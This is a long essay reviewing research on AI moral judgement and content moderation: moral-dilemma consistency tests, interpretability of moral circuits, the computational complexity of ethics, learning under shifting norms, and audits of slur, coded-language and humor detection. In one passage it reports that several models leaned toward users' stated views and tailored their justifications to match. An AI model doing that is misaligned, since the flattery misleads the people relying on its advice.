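Researchers simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with no obvious right answer. In each one, a user describes a problem, gives a reason for acting and a reason against, and then asks what to do. The researchers varied the order of the two reasons, whether they came in one message or two, whether the user stated a view, and whether the user added something new. A language model rated each final answer from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"), and its ratings matched those of human raters exactly in 86% of a sample. The test doesn't need a list of correct answers because, if an irrelevant change reverses the answer to a dilemma, at least one of the two answers rests on a bad reason.

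All four models ignored irrelevant additions, but these were small talk about the weather, so this does not overturn Kilov and colleagues' result. Separating a remark about rain from a dilemma about honesty is much easier than finding the one important detail in a story full of plausible ones. The models also responded to relevant additions, by as much as 0.66 points, though Claude responded less than the others.

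Other changes swayed the models more than they should have. Reversing the order of the two reasons reversed the recommendation in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the reasons across two messages instead of one reversed it in 10–24% of cases, and the models then gave more weight to the later reason. GPT and both Gemini models also leaned towards the user's stated view, by 2–6.5% of the scale on average, and adjusted their justifications to match. Claude showed no significant lean.

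Some of these flips may be less serious than they sound. The dilemmas are balanced by design, so a small shift is enough to turn a weak yes into a weak no. A user's opinion about her own life can also be a legitimate reason to change the answer, since she has to live with the decision. And no people took the same test, so we can't say that a human adviser would be steadier. Flips caused by the order of the information are harder to excuse, because a moderation system could keep or remove a comment depending on whether it read the complaint or the poster's defence last.

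### Manners and morals inside a model

A system that judged manners and morals in the same way might accept "others did it" as an excuse too often or too rarely. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for the distinction between manners and morals inside 14 open-weight models. All were small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and came from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families.

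The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words, with one version better than the other. Some pairs differ morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differ in manners, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence, and a third group involves no judgement of conduct. Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, confirmed 227 pairs. The researchers then tested attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They copied a head's output from one version of a pair into the other and measured how much the model's answer changed.

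The heads that moved moral answers moved the other judgements of conduct about as much. The ratio of their share of the total effect on moral pairs to their share on the other normative pairs was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. The heads also affect answers to ordinary moral questions. When the researchers disabled them on 400 scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, the gap between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct shrank by 37–39%, compared with 1–3% when they disabled randomly chosen heads.

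The models could nevertheless distinguish between kinds of norm, such as morals and manners. When asked which kind of norm a phrase involved, they gave the highest probability to the annotators' category in 81–92% of cases. But this information had little influence on their verdicts. Removing the internal signal for "moral" weakened moral preferences by 2–11% in seven of the eight models tested this way.

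We can't yet conclude that these models don't reason morally. Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate faculty for moral judgement or apply a general one, and a model that uses the same mechanism for moral and other judgements could still respond to the right considerations. An experiment more useful for moderation would add "everyone here does it" to each pair and test whether this excuses bad manners more than cruelty. Liga and colleagues did not test that. Their results also come from short phrases in small models, which are weak evidence about the large systems that people consult.

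### Judging people and models by their verdicts

Defenders of the models can reply that we judge people in the same way. A forum chooses moderators who have shown good sense, without examining how they think. People's explanations of their judgements are often rationalisations, and their principles only loosely match those judgements. MINT Lab cites a study in which people's abstract values accounted for only 17–38% of the variation in their judgements of concrete cases. The figure for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 was lower, at 1–10%, but the human figure also suggests inconsistent reasoning.

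The reply is right that we should not demand proof from machines that no person could give. But the same record of good verdicts is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. A human moderator who handles an unfamiliar case well has probably understood something about it, whereas a model may have seen a hundred similar cases in its training data. A good record is also a better guide when new cases resemble old ones. In a forum whose words and norms stay the same, 95% agreement with the moderators might be reason enough to use a classifier, however it reaches its verdicts. Once the words or norms change, the record is a weaker guide, because it measures agreement on the forum as it used to be.

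Competence tests don't require looking inside anyone's head, because testers can change one fact at a time and watch the verdict. For "Look at that gammon, pink all over", under a picture of a man in the politics forum of 2019, the test might look like this:

| Change | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|
| The picture shows a roast | Yes, the comment is now about food |
| The man posted the picture himself and joked that he was a gammon | Probably, since he invited the remark |
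| The man has a skin condition and has asked members not to mention it | Yes, towards removal |
| Regulars who used to laugh at the word have begun to report it | Yes under the forum's norm, no under a principle against ridiculing people for their skin |
| The comment appears on a Tuesday instead of a Monday | No |
| The person consulting the system says she would leave it up | No, unless she decides for the forum |

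A performance test would use only the original comment and compare the system's verdict with those of the moderators, who may disagree with each other. A classifier that removes every comment containing "gammon" could pass that test, but it would fail on the roast. A system that had learned the forum's old verdicts might handle the roast but fail when the regulars change their minds. Kilov and colleagues' results suggest a harder version, in which the man's request about his skin is forty replies further up and the tester doesn't point it out. Tennant and colleagues' results suggest showing the complaint and the defence in both orders.

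A person could take the same test, so it meets the demand for equal treatment. Its weakness is that the tester can't try every combination of facts, so she has to change only the facts she thinks matter. Six facts that may each be present or absent give 64 versions of the case, and twenty give more than a million. A test written before 2017 would probably have left out the man's politics.

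## What ethical judgement costs to compute

Each fact added to a test case doubles the number of versions to try, and a moderator who has to judge several comments together faces the same doubling with each added comment. Computational complexity theory studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with its size. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, applies it to the main moral theories and concludes that a perfect moral machine is impossible.

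### Choosing which comments to hide

Suppose a quarrel over the word "gammon" has run to 30 comments, and a moderator must choose which to hide. If the effect of hiding one comment doesn't depend on which others are hidden, she needs only 30 separate checks. But it often does. Hiding only the original insult makes the people who replied angrily look like the aggressors, while hiding only their replies leaves the insult unanswered. To be sure of the best result, she has to compare every combination of hidden and visible comments, and there are 2³⁰ of these, or about 1.07 billion.

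| Comments | Separate checks | Combinations | Time at a billion combinations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 1.07 billion | About 1 second |
| 50 | 50 | 1.13 million billion | About 13 days |
| 60 | 60 | 1.15 billion billion | About 37 years |

Stenseke makes the same point with a salad bar, where ingredients that taste good alone can taste horrible together. He writes that 60 ingredients would take 37 billion years at this speed, but the correct figure is 37 years. The time still grows so fast that a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more comments in the same time.

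The amount of computation depends much more on how the comments affect each other than on how many there are. If a combination can have any score at all, a program has to check every combination, because any it skips might be the best. Real threads probably have more structure. Suppose the effect of hiding a comment depends only on whether the comment it directly answers is visible. A program can then start from the last replies and work back to the first comment, recording the best score for each branch both when the comment above it is hidden and when it is visible. A comment and the one it answers can each be hidden or visible, which gives four cases, so 30 comments take about 120 small steps and 60 take about 240.

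### Tractable, NP-hard and undecidable problems

A problem is tractable, in the usual technical sense, if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size n, such as n, n² or n³. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps does not meet this standard, because 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every polynomial. The definition is only a rough guide to what is practical, since a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps meets the standard but is too slow to use, and one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs only 32 when n is 5.

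Some problems have answers that are easy to check but seem hard to find. One example is deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of very large whole numbers add up exactly to a given target. Anyone can check a proposed selection by adding it up, but nobody knows a method of finding one that stays fast for every list. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, has not been proved.

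PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and they are probably harder than NP-complete problems. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. Alan Turing's 1936 example is the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

These labels describe the worst case of general problems with no limit on size, so a single decision about 30 comments can't be NP-hard.

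### What each moral theory asks for

Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes, and deontologists judge them by rules or duties. Virtue ethics is about good character, which people develop through experience. Stenseke turns each theory into computational tasks and collects existing results on how hard the tasks are.

| Theory | Task | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Choose one of n actions whose outcomes are known | About n steps |
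| Consequentialism | Choose the best combination of n actions | About 2ⁿ steps, and more if their order matters |
| Consequentialism | Calculate exact probabilities in an arbitrary network of causes | NP-hard |
| Consequentialism | Plan a limited number of steps with partial information | PSPACE-complete |
| Consequentialism | Plan with partial information and no end date | Undecidable |
| Deontology | Look up the stored rule for a case already recognised | A constant number of steps |
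| Deontology | Decide what follows logically from rules that use "all" and "some" | Undecidable |
| Deontology | Find the stable pattern of conduct with the greatest joint benefit | NP-hard |
| Virtue ethics | Learn the best threshold rule when no such rule fits all the examples | NP-hard |

For consequentialists, the 2ⁿ figure is too low unless the moderator already knows what each combination will lead to. Otherwise she has to predict how likely hiding an insult is to calm its target, and how likely calming him is to keep his friends out of the quarrel. Calculating such probabilities exactly is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating them to a guaranteed accuracy. She also sees only what members post or report, and each of her decisions changes what she sees next.

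Stenseke describes a related problem in which a kindergarten has fewer babysitters than children, and the unattended children may get into mischief. A forum with more active threads than moderators has much the same problem. No tractable method can guarantee even a nearly optimal schedule for every problem of this kind.

Deontology has a reputation for needing less computation than consequentialism, with some reason. Stenseke reports work by Lindner and colleagues on checking whether a plan is morally permissible. The time needed grows only in proportion to the plan's size under deontological principles, but the problem is PSPACE-complete under utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total well-being. However, a stored rule is fast only if somebody has already found the right rule and the system can tell when it applies. For example, a system given the rule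 "Hide attacks on people for their race or age" must still decide whether "gammon" is such an attack.

The Golden Rule asks people to treat others as they would like to be treated. On the simplest reading, an agent checks each possible action against its own preferences, so three actions and five preferences take 15 checks. Checking the same actions against five preferences for each of 10,000 forum members takes 150,000 checks, which is easy for a computer. Finding out what those members want is much harder, and a count of steps leaves that work out.

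Game theory applies to rules that depend on how other people behave. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Finding the equilibrium with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard. It is easier to find *some* equilibrium in which people coordinate through a shared signal, such as a traffic light. A posted forum rule could be such a signal. However, an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it.

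For virtue ethics, Stenseke analyses only the ability to learn, because this kind of mathematics is far from able to describe human character. In the simplest case, a learner chooses from a list of H candidate rules, one of which is exactly right. The learner needs about (1/ε) × ln(H/δ) random examples to find a rule with an error of at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With a billion candidate rules, a maximum error of 5% and 99% confidence, it needs only about 500 examples. Searching through a billion rules for one that fits may take much more work than collecting the examples.

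Applying a learned rule takes little computation, so a trained classifier can score a comment quickly. Scoring comments one at a time also avoids the problem of combinations, but only because it leaves out how hiding one comment affects the others.

### The argument that perfect moral machines are impossible

Stenseke's conclusion depends on several assumptions, which we can set out as follows:

1. A perfect moral machine would find the answer that its moral theory ranks best, in every case the theory covers, and soon enough to act on it.
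2. The main moral theories pose problems that are NP-hard or harder, including some that are undecidable.
3. No algorithm solves every case of an undecidable problem and, if P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.
4. No physical machine is faster than an ordinary computer by more than a polynomial factor.
5. Therefore no machine is perfect.

The fourth premise is the extended Church–Turing thesis. Stenseke says the conclusion holds even if this thesis is false, but the argument depends on it being true. Future quantum computers may violate the thesis, though they still couldn't solve undecidable problems.

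The argument looks sound if we accept the first premise, but that premise is very strong. It requires the best answer in every case that could arise under a theory, including threads with a million interacting comments, while a forum only needs good decisions about the threads it actually gets.

Typical cases may be much easier than the worst ones, as in the thread where each comment affects only its direct replies. Stenseke notes that many NP-hard problems become manageable when some feature of them stays small. The complexity results don't measure how often a forum produces hard cases, so an operator can't use them to predict how often a system will fail. But a forum can't rely on getting typical cases, because people who want to evade moderation look for cases that the system handles badly.

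A system could also settle for an answer close to the best. Some intractable problems have fast methods that guarantee such an answer, but others, such as scheduling the babysitters, do not. Stenseke objects that somebody must still justify how close is close enough, which is fair, because a single score can hide who bears the loss. If a choice of comments prevents 99% of the harm that the best choice would prevent, the remaining 1% might be mild rudeness spread over the whole thread, or it might all fall on one member. This is a reason to choose the approximation carefully, but it doesn't show that only the exact optimum is morally acceptable, and most forum rules don't require the optimum.

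People face the same limits. No human moderator can compare a billion combinations, so if the argument rules out perfect moral machines, it presumably rules out perfect moral people too, and gives a forum no reason to prefer one to the other. Stenseke largely accepts this and proposes a "Moral Tractability Thesis", the view that moral thinking has to be tractable for the agent doing it. A theory meant to guide action should then demand only what the agent can work out. This would excuse a moderator who misses the best combination among 60 comments, but not one who overlooks an obvious insult.

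A consequentialist can answer that her theory defines what makes an action right and was never meant as a method of calculation. One combination of comments to hide may be the best even if nobody can find it. I think this reply succeeds, but it leaves open what a moderator or a machine should do.

Limited ability can even help people cooperate. Suppose two players repeat the game of cooperating or defecting for a number of rounds that both know in advance. Perfectly rational players defect every time, because defecting is the better choice in the last round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Stenseke cites a 1985 result by Neyman that stable cooperation becomes possible if the players have too little memory to count the rounds.

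*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) argues instead that machines that infer moral principles from examples can't reproduce human moral reasoning, because the halting problem makes such reasoning intractable for them. This argument is weaker than Stenseke's. The halting problem shows that no program can predict the behaviour of *every* program, but that doesn't imply that a question about an insult is undecidable. The argument also assumes that human reasoning escapes the limit, which is at least as controversial as the conclusion. And a practical system can stop after a fixed time and pass the case to a moderator.

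### Using limited effort well

If nobody can always compute the best answer, an agent has to decide how much effort each case deserves. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine et al., 2025) proposes a way to do this. Contractualism judges conduct by what the people affected would agree to. Getting everyone's actual agreement takes a lot of time and resources, so an AI system would approximate it with less demanding methods and save the more demanding ones for cases that need them.

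In a forum, an AI system might deal with an ordinary insult in one step by applying a fixed rule. If a man calls himself a gammon and a friend repeats the joke, the system could work out what the two of them would accept. If members are divided over a new word, the operator could ask them. Applying the fixed rule takes almost no computation, but the result will sometimes be wrong. Members' answers are much better evidence of what they would agree to, though collecting them is slow.

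*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) also starts from what moral problems require of agents with limited resources. It contrasts this approach with the traditional view of morality as following a fixed theory, which a machine would implement as static rules or values.

This approach seems more useful for moderation than asking whether perfection is possible. But the system must recognise which cases need more thought, and that takes computation too. Kilov and colleagues' results are discouraging, because several models did worse than lay people at noticing the relevant features of a new story. A system that misses the man's request about his skin condition will treat an unusual case as routine and apply the quick rule, which will give the wrong verdict.

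Stenseke adds that quick rules rely on "optimistic conservatism", the hope that whatever worked before is still good. If a forum's regulars stop finding the "gammon" joke funny, the quick rule will keep giving the old verdict until somebody reconsiders it.

### When the standard changes during learning

The estimate of 500 examples assumed that the right rule stays the same. When it changes, a learner faces a trade-off. More examples reduce the error that comes from having a small sample, but the additional examples are older and more of them reflect a standard that members have abandoned. A simple formula illustrates this:

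error = √(d/m) + Δm

Here m is the number of recent examples that the learner uses, and Δ is the share of cases whose correct verdict changes between one example and the next. The complexity of the rule, d, is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the family of rules from which the learner chooses, meaning the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. For example, a straight line can divide three suitably placed points on a page into any two groups, but no set of four points allows this, so d is 3 for straight lines.

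The first term is the sampling error, and the second is the error from outdated examples. After m examples, up to Δm of the correct verdicts have changed. The formula is an illustration, and nobody has proved it for real forums. The table uses d = 100 and Δ = 0.00001, which I chose to make the arithmetic simple.

| Recent examples used (m) | Sampling error | Error from staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
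| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 6,300 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 20,000 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 50,000 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The best choice is about 6,300 examples, with an error of about 0.19, meaning nearly one verdict in five is wrong. Using 50,000 examples is worse than using 1,000. A faster computer doesn't help, because the problem is a shortage of recent evidence.

Faster labelling reduces the error, but slowly. Moderators who label 100 posts a day collect 6,300 in nine weeks. If they label 200 a day while the standard changes at the same speed, Δ halves, the best number of examples rises to about 10,000, and the error falls to about 0.15. Halving the error would take eight times as many labels a day.

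Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, proved limits for a similar problem. Their learner resembles Rip van Winkle, who wakes up, judges one case, hears the right answer and goes back to sleep while the world changes a little. They asked how large Δ can be if the learner's chance of a mistake is to stay at or below ε. Apart from constant factors, they found that:

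- a learner that uses only recent examples, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them, can tolerate a Δ of up to ε²/(d ln(1/ε));
- a version that runs in polynomial time for many families of rules can tolerate ε²/(d² ln(1/ε));
- for two common families, no learner can tolerate more than ε²/d, even with unlimited computing power.

One of these two families contains rules that add up weighted features of a case and compare the total with a threshold, which is roughly how moderation scores often work. For this family the proof gives a constant of about 55. With 100 features and Δ = 0.00001, no learner can guarantee an error below about 0.4%. This limit is far below the 19% in the illustration, so it leaves a lot of room for better methods. With d = 100, the guarantee for the polynomial-time version covers only about a hundredth as much change, again apart from constants, so the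 need to compute efficiently adds to the problem of staleness.

These bounds assume that at every moment some rule in the family is exactly right. Helmbold and Long also consider the case where no rule fits perfectly, which is probably closer to moderation, since no simple rule captures all of a forum's verdicts. A learner can then stay within ε of the best available rule if Δ is at most a constant times ε³/(d ln(1/ε)). Ignoring the logarithm, the error grows with the cube root of dΔ, as in the illustration.

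On forums, both what people write and how members judge it change. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment*, a 1998 technical report from the University of California, Santa Cruz, describes a method that handles both changes at once. If both are slow, the method's error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

Slow change is a strong assumption for a forum, where a growing minority can suddenly win over everyone else. Suppose the members turn against a type of joke overnight, and the system learns from the latest 6,300 examples, which arrive at 100 a day. The old verdicts on such jokes will outnumber the new ones for about a month, so a system that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements may keep approving the jokes until then.

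## Reading what a post means: irony, coded language and reclaimed words

Helmbold and Long's learner only has to judge cases that have already been described to it, but a moderator first has to work out what the poster was doing. A rule against insults applies to someone who calls a man a gammon, but usually not to someone who repeats the word to complain about it. A system that confuses these two acts will remove complaints along with insults.

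### The same word in different acts

Each of the mild examples below could mislead a system that looks only for rude or polite words.

| Use | Example | What settles the meaning | Does a system that reads only the comment receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony: meaning the opposite of what one says | "Great parking" under a photo of a car in a hedge | The picture | No |
| Quotation: repeating another person's words | "My uncle called me a gammon at lunch" | Usually the sentence itself | Usually |
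| Counter-speech: defending the target of an insult | "Gammon? Try answering his point" | The comment it replies to | No |
| Coded language: hiding a meaning from outsiders | "The weather is awful today", in a forum whose members call their moderator "the weather" | The members' convention, and when they adopted it | Only if its training data covered the convention |
| Reclaimed slur: using an insult in a friendly or proud sense within the insulted group | "Morning, fellow gammons", from one red-faced Brexit supporter to another | Who is speaking, and to whom | Rarely |

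An operator can fairly easily give a system the thread, the picture and the date, but the speaker's identity is harder to provide. Many people don't state their race or sexual orientation online and wouldn't want a platform to record it, and a system that guessed from their writing style would often be wrong. Even knowing the speaker's group doesn't always show whether a word is meant as an insult, since people also insult members of their own group.

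### Community members disagree about reclaimed slurs

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people from groups targeted by three slurs to label 300 posts, 100 containing each slur. The slurs were the n-word, used against Black people, the f-word, used against gay men, and the b-word, used against women. Nearly half the posts came from Twitter and the rest from existing hate speech and toxicity datasets. The annotators saw only the text. They had to assume that the author belonged to the targeted group and say whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author did not.

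The annotators agreed very little. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When the researchers combined pride and camaraderie into a single "reclaimed" answer, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The highest value for any question was 0.33, on whether a use of the b-word was derogatory.

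Some of this disagreement comes from missing context. One post joked that women badly wanted "a lemonade moment". One reader took this as a reference to the singer Beyoncé, who has an album called *Lemonade*. Another thought it was nonsense, and the two chose opposite labels. Some posts didn't fit the questions because the f-word meant cigarettes or the b-word meant a dog.

But even when all the annotators assumed that a post's author belonged to the group, they often disagreed about whether to report it (alpha was only 0.17 to 0.20). In interviews, annotators connected their views to their own experience with the words. A forum that recruits moderators from the affected group will therefore get better-informed judgements, but it can't expect those moderators to all agree.

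### An audit of nine systems

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used the same 300 posts to audit nine AI systems. Four were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama) and four were moderation models (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). The baseline was Perspective API, an older scoring tool that Google is withdrawing. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and the majority label counted as correct.

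Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance, on the same scale as alpha. Across all three slurs, the systems' kappa with the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. The results differed by slur:

| Slur | Agreement among annotators (alpha) | Agreement between systems and the majority (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| b-word | 0.21 | Low, but the highest of the three |
| f-word | 0.10 | Slightly positive or negative, depending on the model family |
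| n-word | −0.03 | Negative for nearly every system, with a best score of 0.04 |

About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that labelled every post "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only when the prompt included definitions of the two labels. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Training a model specifically for moderation made no consistent difference. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the model Google built it from, but WildGuard did worse than WildLlama, and the models in the other two pairs performed about equally.

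What happens to a post may therefore depend on which system the platform has bought. The Dominican Republic Post's *Why do AI models struggle with online hate speech detection?* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, describes a similar result from the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers there compared seven moderation systems and found that OpenAI's sometimes scored hate speech less than half as high as others did.

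Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. The kappa figures are weak evidence for this, because the annotators also agreed least about the n-word. If six people agree no more often than they would by chance, we can learn little about the post from their majority vote, and even an excellent reader would have trouble matching it.

How often the systems flag such posts provides better evidence. Chance and colleagues found that Perspective API scored all 100 n-word posts at 0.40 or higher for attacking someone's identity. On average, its scores differed by 0.14 from the share of annotators who would report the post if the author was not Black, and by 0.42 from the share who would report it if the author was Black. In effect, the tool scored the posts as if their authors were not Black. LlamaGuard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word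 and f-word at high rates.

The audit has other limits. Most of the models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. A hundred posts per slur is a small sample. The researchers who built the collection chose posts that an automatic tool had rated either highly toxic or not toxic, so ordinary posts may give different results. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard only report whether a text is unsafe or harmful. The audit counted "unsafe" and "harmful" as "derogatory", but a post can use a slur in a friendly way and still be unsafe because it threatens somebody. WildGuard's makers also designed it for requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

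The human labels have a similar problem. Chance and Chang treated every "neither pride nor camaraderie" answer as derogatory, which presumably includes the posts about cigarettes. Even a model that interpreted those posts correctly would have had no correct label to assign.

### What definitions changed

Chance and Chang tested a second prompt, which defined reclaimed and derogatory use. F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard don't accept such instructions, so their operators couldn't correct them this way.

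The definitions clearly changed the models' explanations. Without them, the models called reclaimed uses of the b-word affectionate or playful, and connected the f-word with LGBTQ identity. With them, the explanations for all three slurs relied on words from the prompt, such as "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride". "Reclamatory", also from the prompt, even became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was *derogatory*, so the models could repeat the definition whichever label they chose.

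Chance and Chang conclude that definitions changed how models justified their decisions more than how they made them. That comparison is hard to defend, because word counts and changed labels have no common scale, and some F1 improvements were substantial. But the ShieldGemma result supports their wider point that the models did not interpret the posts more accurately. The researchers added a sentence to the model's hate speech policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability it gave that a post broke the policy fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the falls were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, largely because the model became more lenient and most of the posts were reclaimed uses. A forum with mostly hostile uses would get a worse result from the same change.

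The general-purpose models may have improved partly because the second prompt told them to assume that the post's author belonged to the group that had reclaimed the word. The annotators had received that instruction from the start, but the first prompt left it out. To separate the effect of this assumption from that of the definitions, the researchers would have to test a prompt with the assumption and no definitions.

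The models also had to sort each post into one of eight categories of slur use, including quotation, counter-speech and sarcasm. When the models were given definitions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 40% and Gemma 2's from 25% to 41%. WildLlama's fell from 28% to 5%, worse than random guessing, because it began putting every post into just three of the categories. Even with the best of these scores, a forum couldn't reliably tell whether a member was using an insult or objecting to it.

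### Coded language

Writers use coded language to hide their meaning from some readers. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) classifies such language by how writers hide a meaning and how readers recover it. The 11 classes include altered spelling, similar sounds, pictures, nicknames and ordinary words with a new agreed meaning.

These classes help explain why coded language is hard to recognise. A reader may need to know how a word sounds, what a picture stands for, or what a particular group has agreed to call something. About 15% of the coded expressions in the researchers' data combined several methods. Writers also replace a code once outsiders understand it, so a list of known terms goes out of date. When the code is an ordinary word with a new meaning, it looks normal and gives a reader no reason to be suspicious.

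Two trained annotators labelled 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky and agreed closely on which contained coded language (kappa 0.85). Firoozfar and colleagues then tested three recent models on these posts and on 800 Chinese Google Maps reviews, with and without the taxonomy in the prompt. The table shows the share of posts each model classified correctly.

| Model | English, without taxonomy | English, with taxonomy | Chinese, without taxonomy | Chinese, with taxonomy |
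|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% | 58.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% | 54.9% | 62.9% |

Labelling every post "no coded language" would be right for 55% of the English posts and 51% of the Chinese ones. Without the taxonomy, DeepSeek V4 did barely better than this on the Chinese posts, even though its developer is Chinese. The comparison between English and Chinese doesn't isolate the effect of language, because restaurant reviews and TikTok captions differ in many other ways.

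With the taxonomy, GPT-5.4 found 62% of the coded passages in the English posts, up from 48% without it. But the share of its flagged passages that were really coded fell from 79% to 71%. An incomplete taxonomy can also do harm, since GPT-5.4 was less accurate with two of the four older taxonomies the researchers tried than with none.

Finding a hidden meaning also doesn't show that a post breaks a rule. People use codes to harass others, but also to discuss their own health or sexuality on platforms that might suppress the plain words. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore recommend their method for initial screening, not automatic removal. Judging whether a post breaks a rule still requires knowing who is speaking to whom, and why.

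### Jokes, memes and tone of voice

*Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,000 written jokes, about 6,000 memes and 1,200 short videos, mostly in English or Arabic. Seven volunteers labelled each item as safe or harmful, and divided the harmful ones into explicit jokes, which anyone can recognise, and implicit ones, which the audience has to work out. The table shows the share of harmful jokes that GPT-5.2 recognised as harmful.

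| Material | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 90% | 88% |
| English memes | 89% | 50% |
| Arabic text | 86% | 72% |
| Arabic memes | 47% | 42% |

In English, GPT-5.2 handled implicit jokes well in text alone but missed half of them in memes. It received both the picture and the caption, so it may have failed to combine them, but the memes and the text contained different jokes, which could also explain the gap. In Arabic memes, it also missed more than half of the explicit jokes. Sharshar and colleagues suspect that models often fail to read the Arabic words in the picture. GPT-5.2 classified 61% of all the Arabic memes correctly, while labelling every one harmful would have been correct for 67%.

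Some apparent misreadings may come from a different standard of harm. The annotation guideline counts a joke as harmful if it contains violent, sexual, religious or similar themes that could cause discomfort. One example compares a wife to treasure because finding her takes a map and a shovel. A model could correctly interpret this as implying that the husband has buried her and still classify it as a harmless dark joke. Gemini 3 Pro labelled only 57% of the explicit English text jokes as harmful, compared with 65% of the implicit ones. Explicit jokes need no decoding, so the model probably applied a more permissive standard than the guideline. Sharshar and colleagues also noticed this permissiveness when they read its answers.

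GPT-5 Pro had the best overall accuracy on videos, at 69%, but labelling every video harmful would have scored 86%. GPT-5 Pro also received the videos without sound, and sound matters for detecting irony. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025), a system that combined words and images had an F1 of 0.67 on Chinese clips and 0.65 on English ones. Adding the voice raised these to 0.75 and 0.73. The voice revealed some sarcasm that the words alone did not, but it also caused the system to label some sincere clips as sarcastic.

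### When the reader matters

The meaning of a remark can depend as much on who hears it as on who says it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, asked 66 Chinese people aged 13 to 21 to collect and label remarks that adults considered harmless. The young people were less likely to find a remark hurtful if it came from a friend than from a stranger. For example, an ambiguous comment on how someone plays a game could be a joke from a friend but rude from a stranger. When a family member's remark did hurt, however, they tended to rate it as more harmful. The comparison between friends and strangers is somewhat unreliable because the researchers took many remarks from public collections and attributed them to strangers.

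Given only the remark, GPT-4o predicted the young people's judgement in 61% of cases. When it was also given the reader's age and gender, the speaker's relationship to the reader and some features of the text, it reached about 68%. Qwen2.5 improved from 54% to 66%, but GLM-4 gained less than one percentage point. The test added all this information at once, so it can't show how much the relationship alone contributed.

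GPT-4o often missed short sarcastic remarks, such as "Actually, everyone knows whether you've worked hard or not." It also flagged harmless jokes and venting. GPT-4o is now an old model, and comparable results for the latest models would be useful, particularly since young people's slang changes quickly.

### Reasoning or missing information?

Giving people and models the same material can help separate poor reasoning from missing information. If people agree on the meaning and a model gets it wrong, the material was probably sufficient and the model's reasoning poor. If people disagree, they may lack information or hold different standards.

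On this test, coded language in English is mainly a problem with the models. Trained annotators agreed closely from the text alone, while the best model misclassified about one post in six. The errors may come from missing knowledge rather than poor reasoning, since a model that has never encountered the convention can't deduce that "the weather" means the moderator. The taxonomy helped because it gave the models signs to look for, but it can't include the meaning of every local code.

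Reclaimed slurs are hard to judge mainly because information is missing and people disagree. The annotators couldn't tell from the text what the author meant, and assuming the author's identity did not bring them into agreement. A stronger model might use the available clues better, but it can't deduce an unknown author's relationship to her reader. Even with every relevant fact, it would have to choose between community members who want different verdicts.

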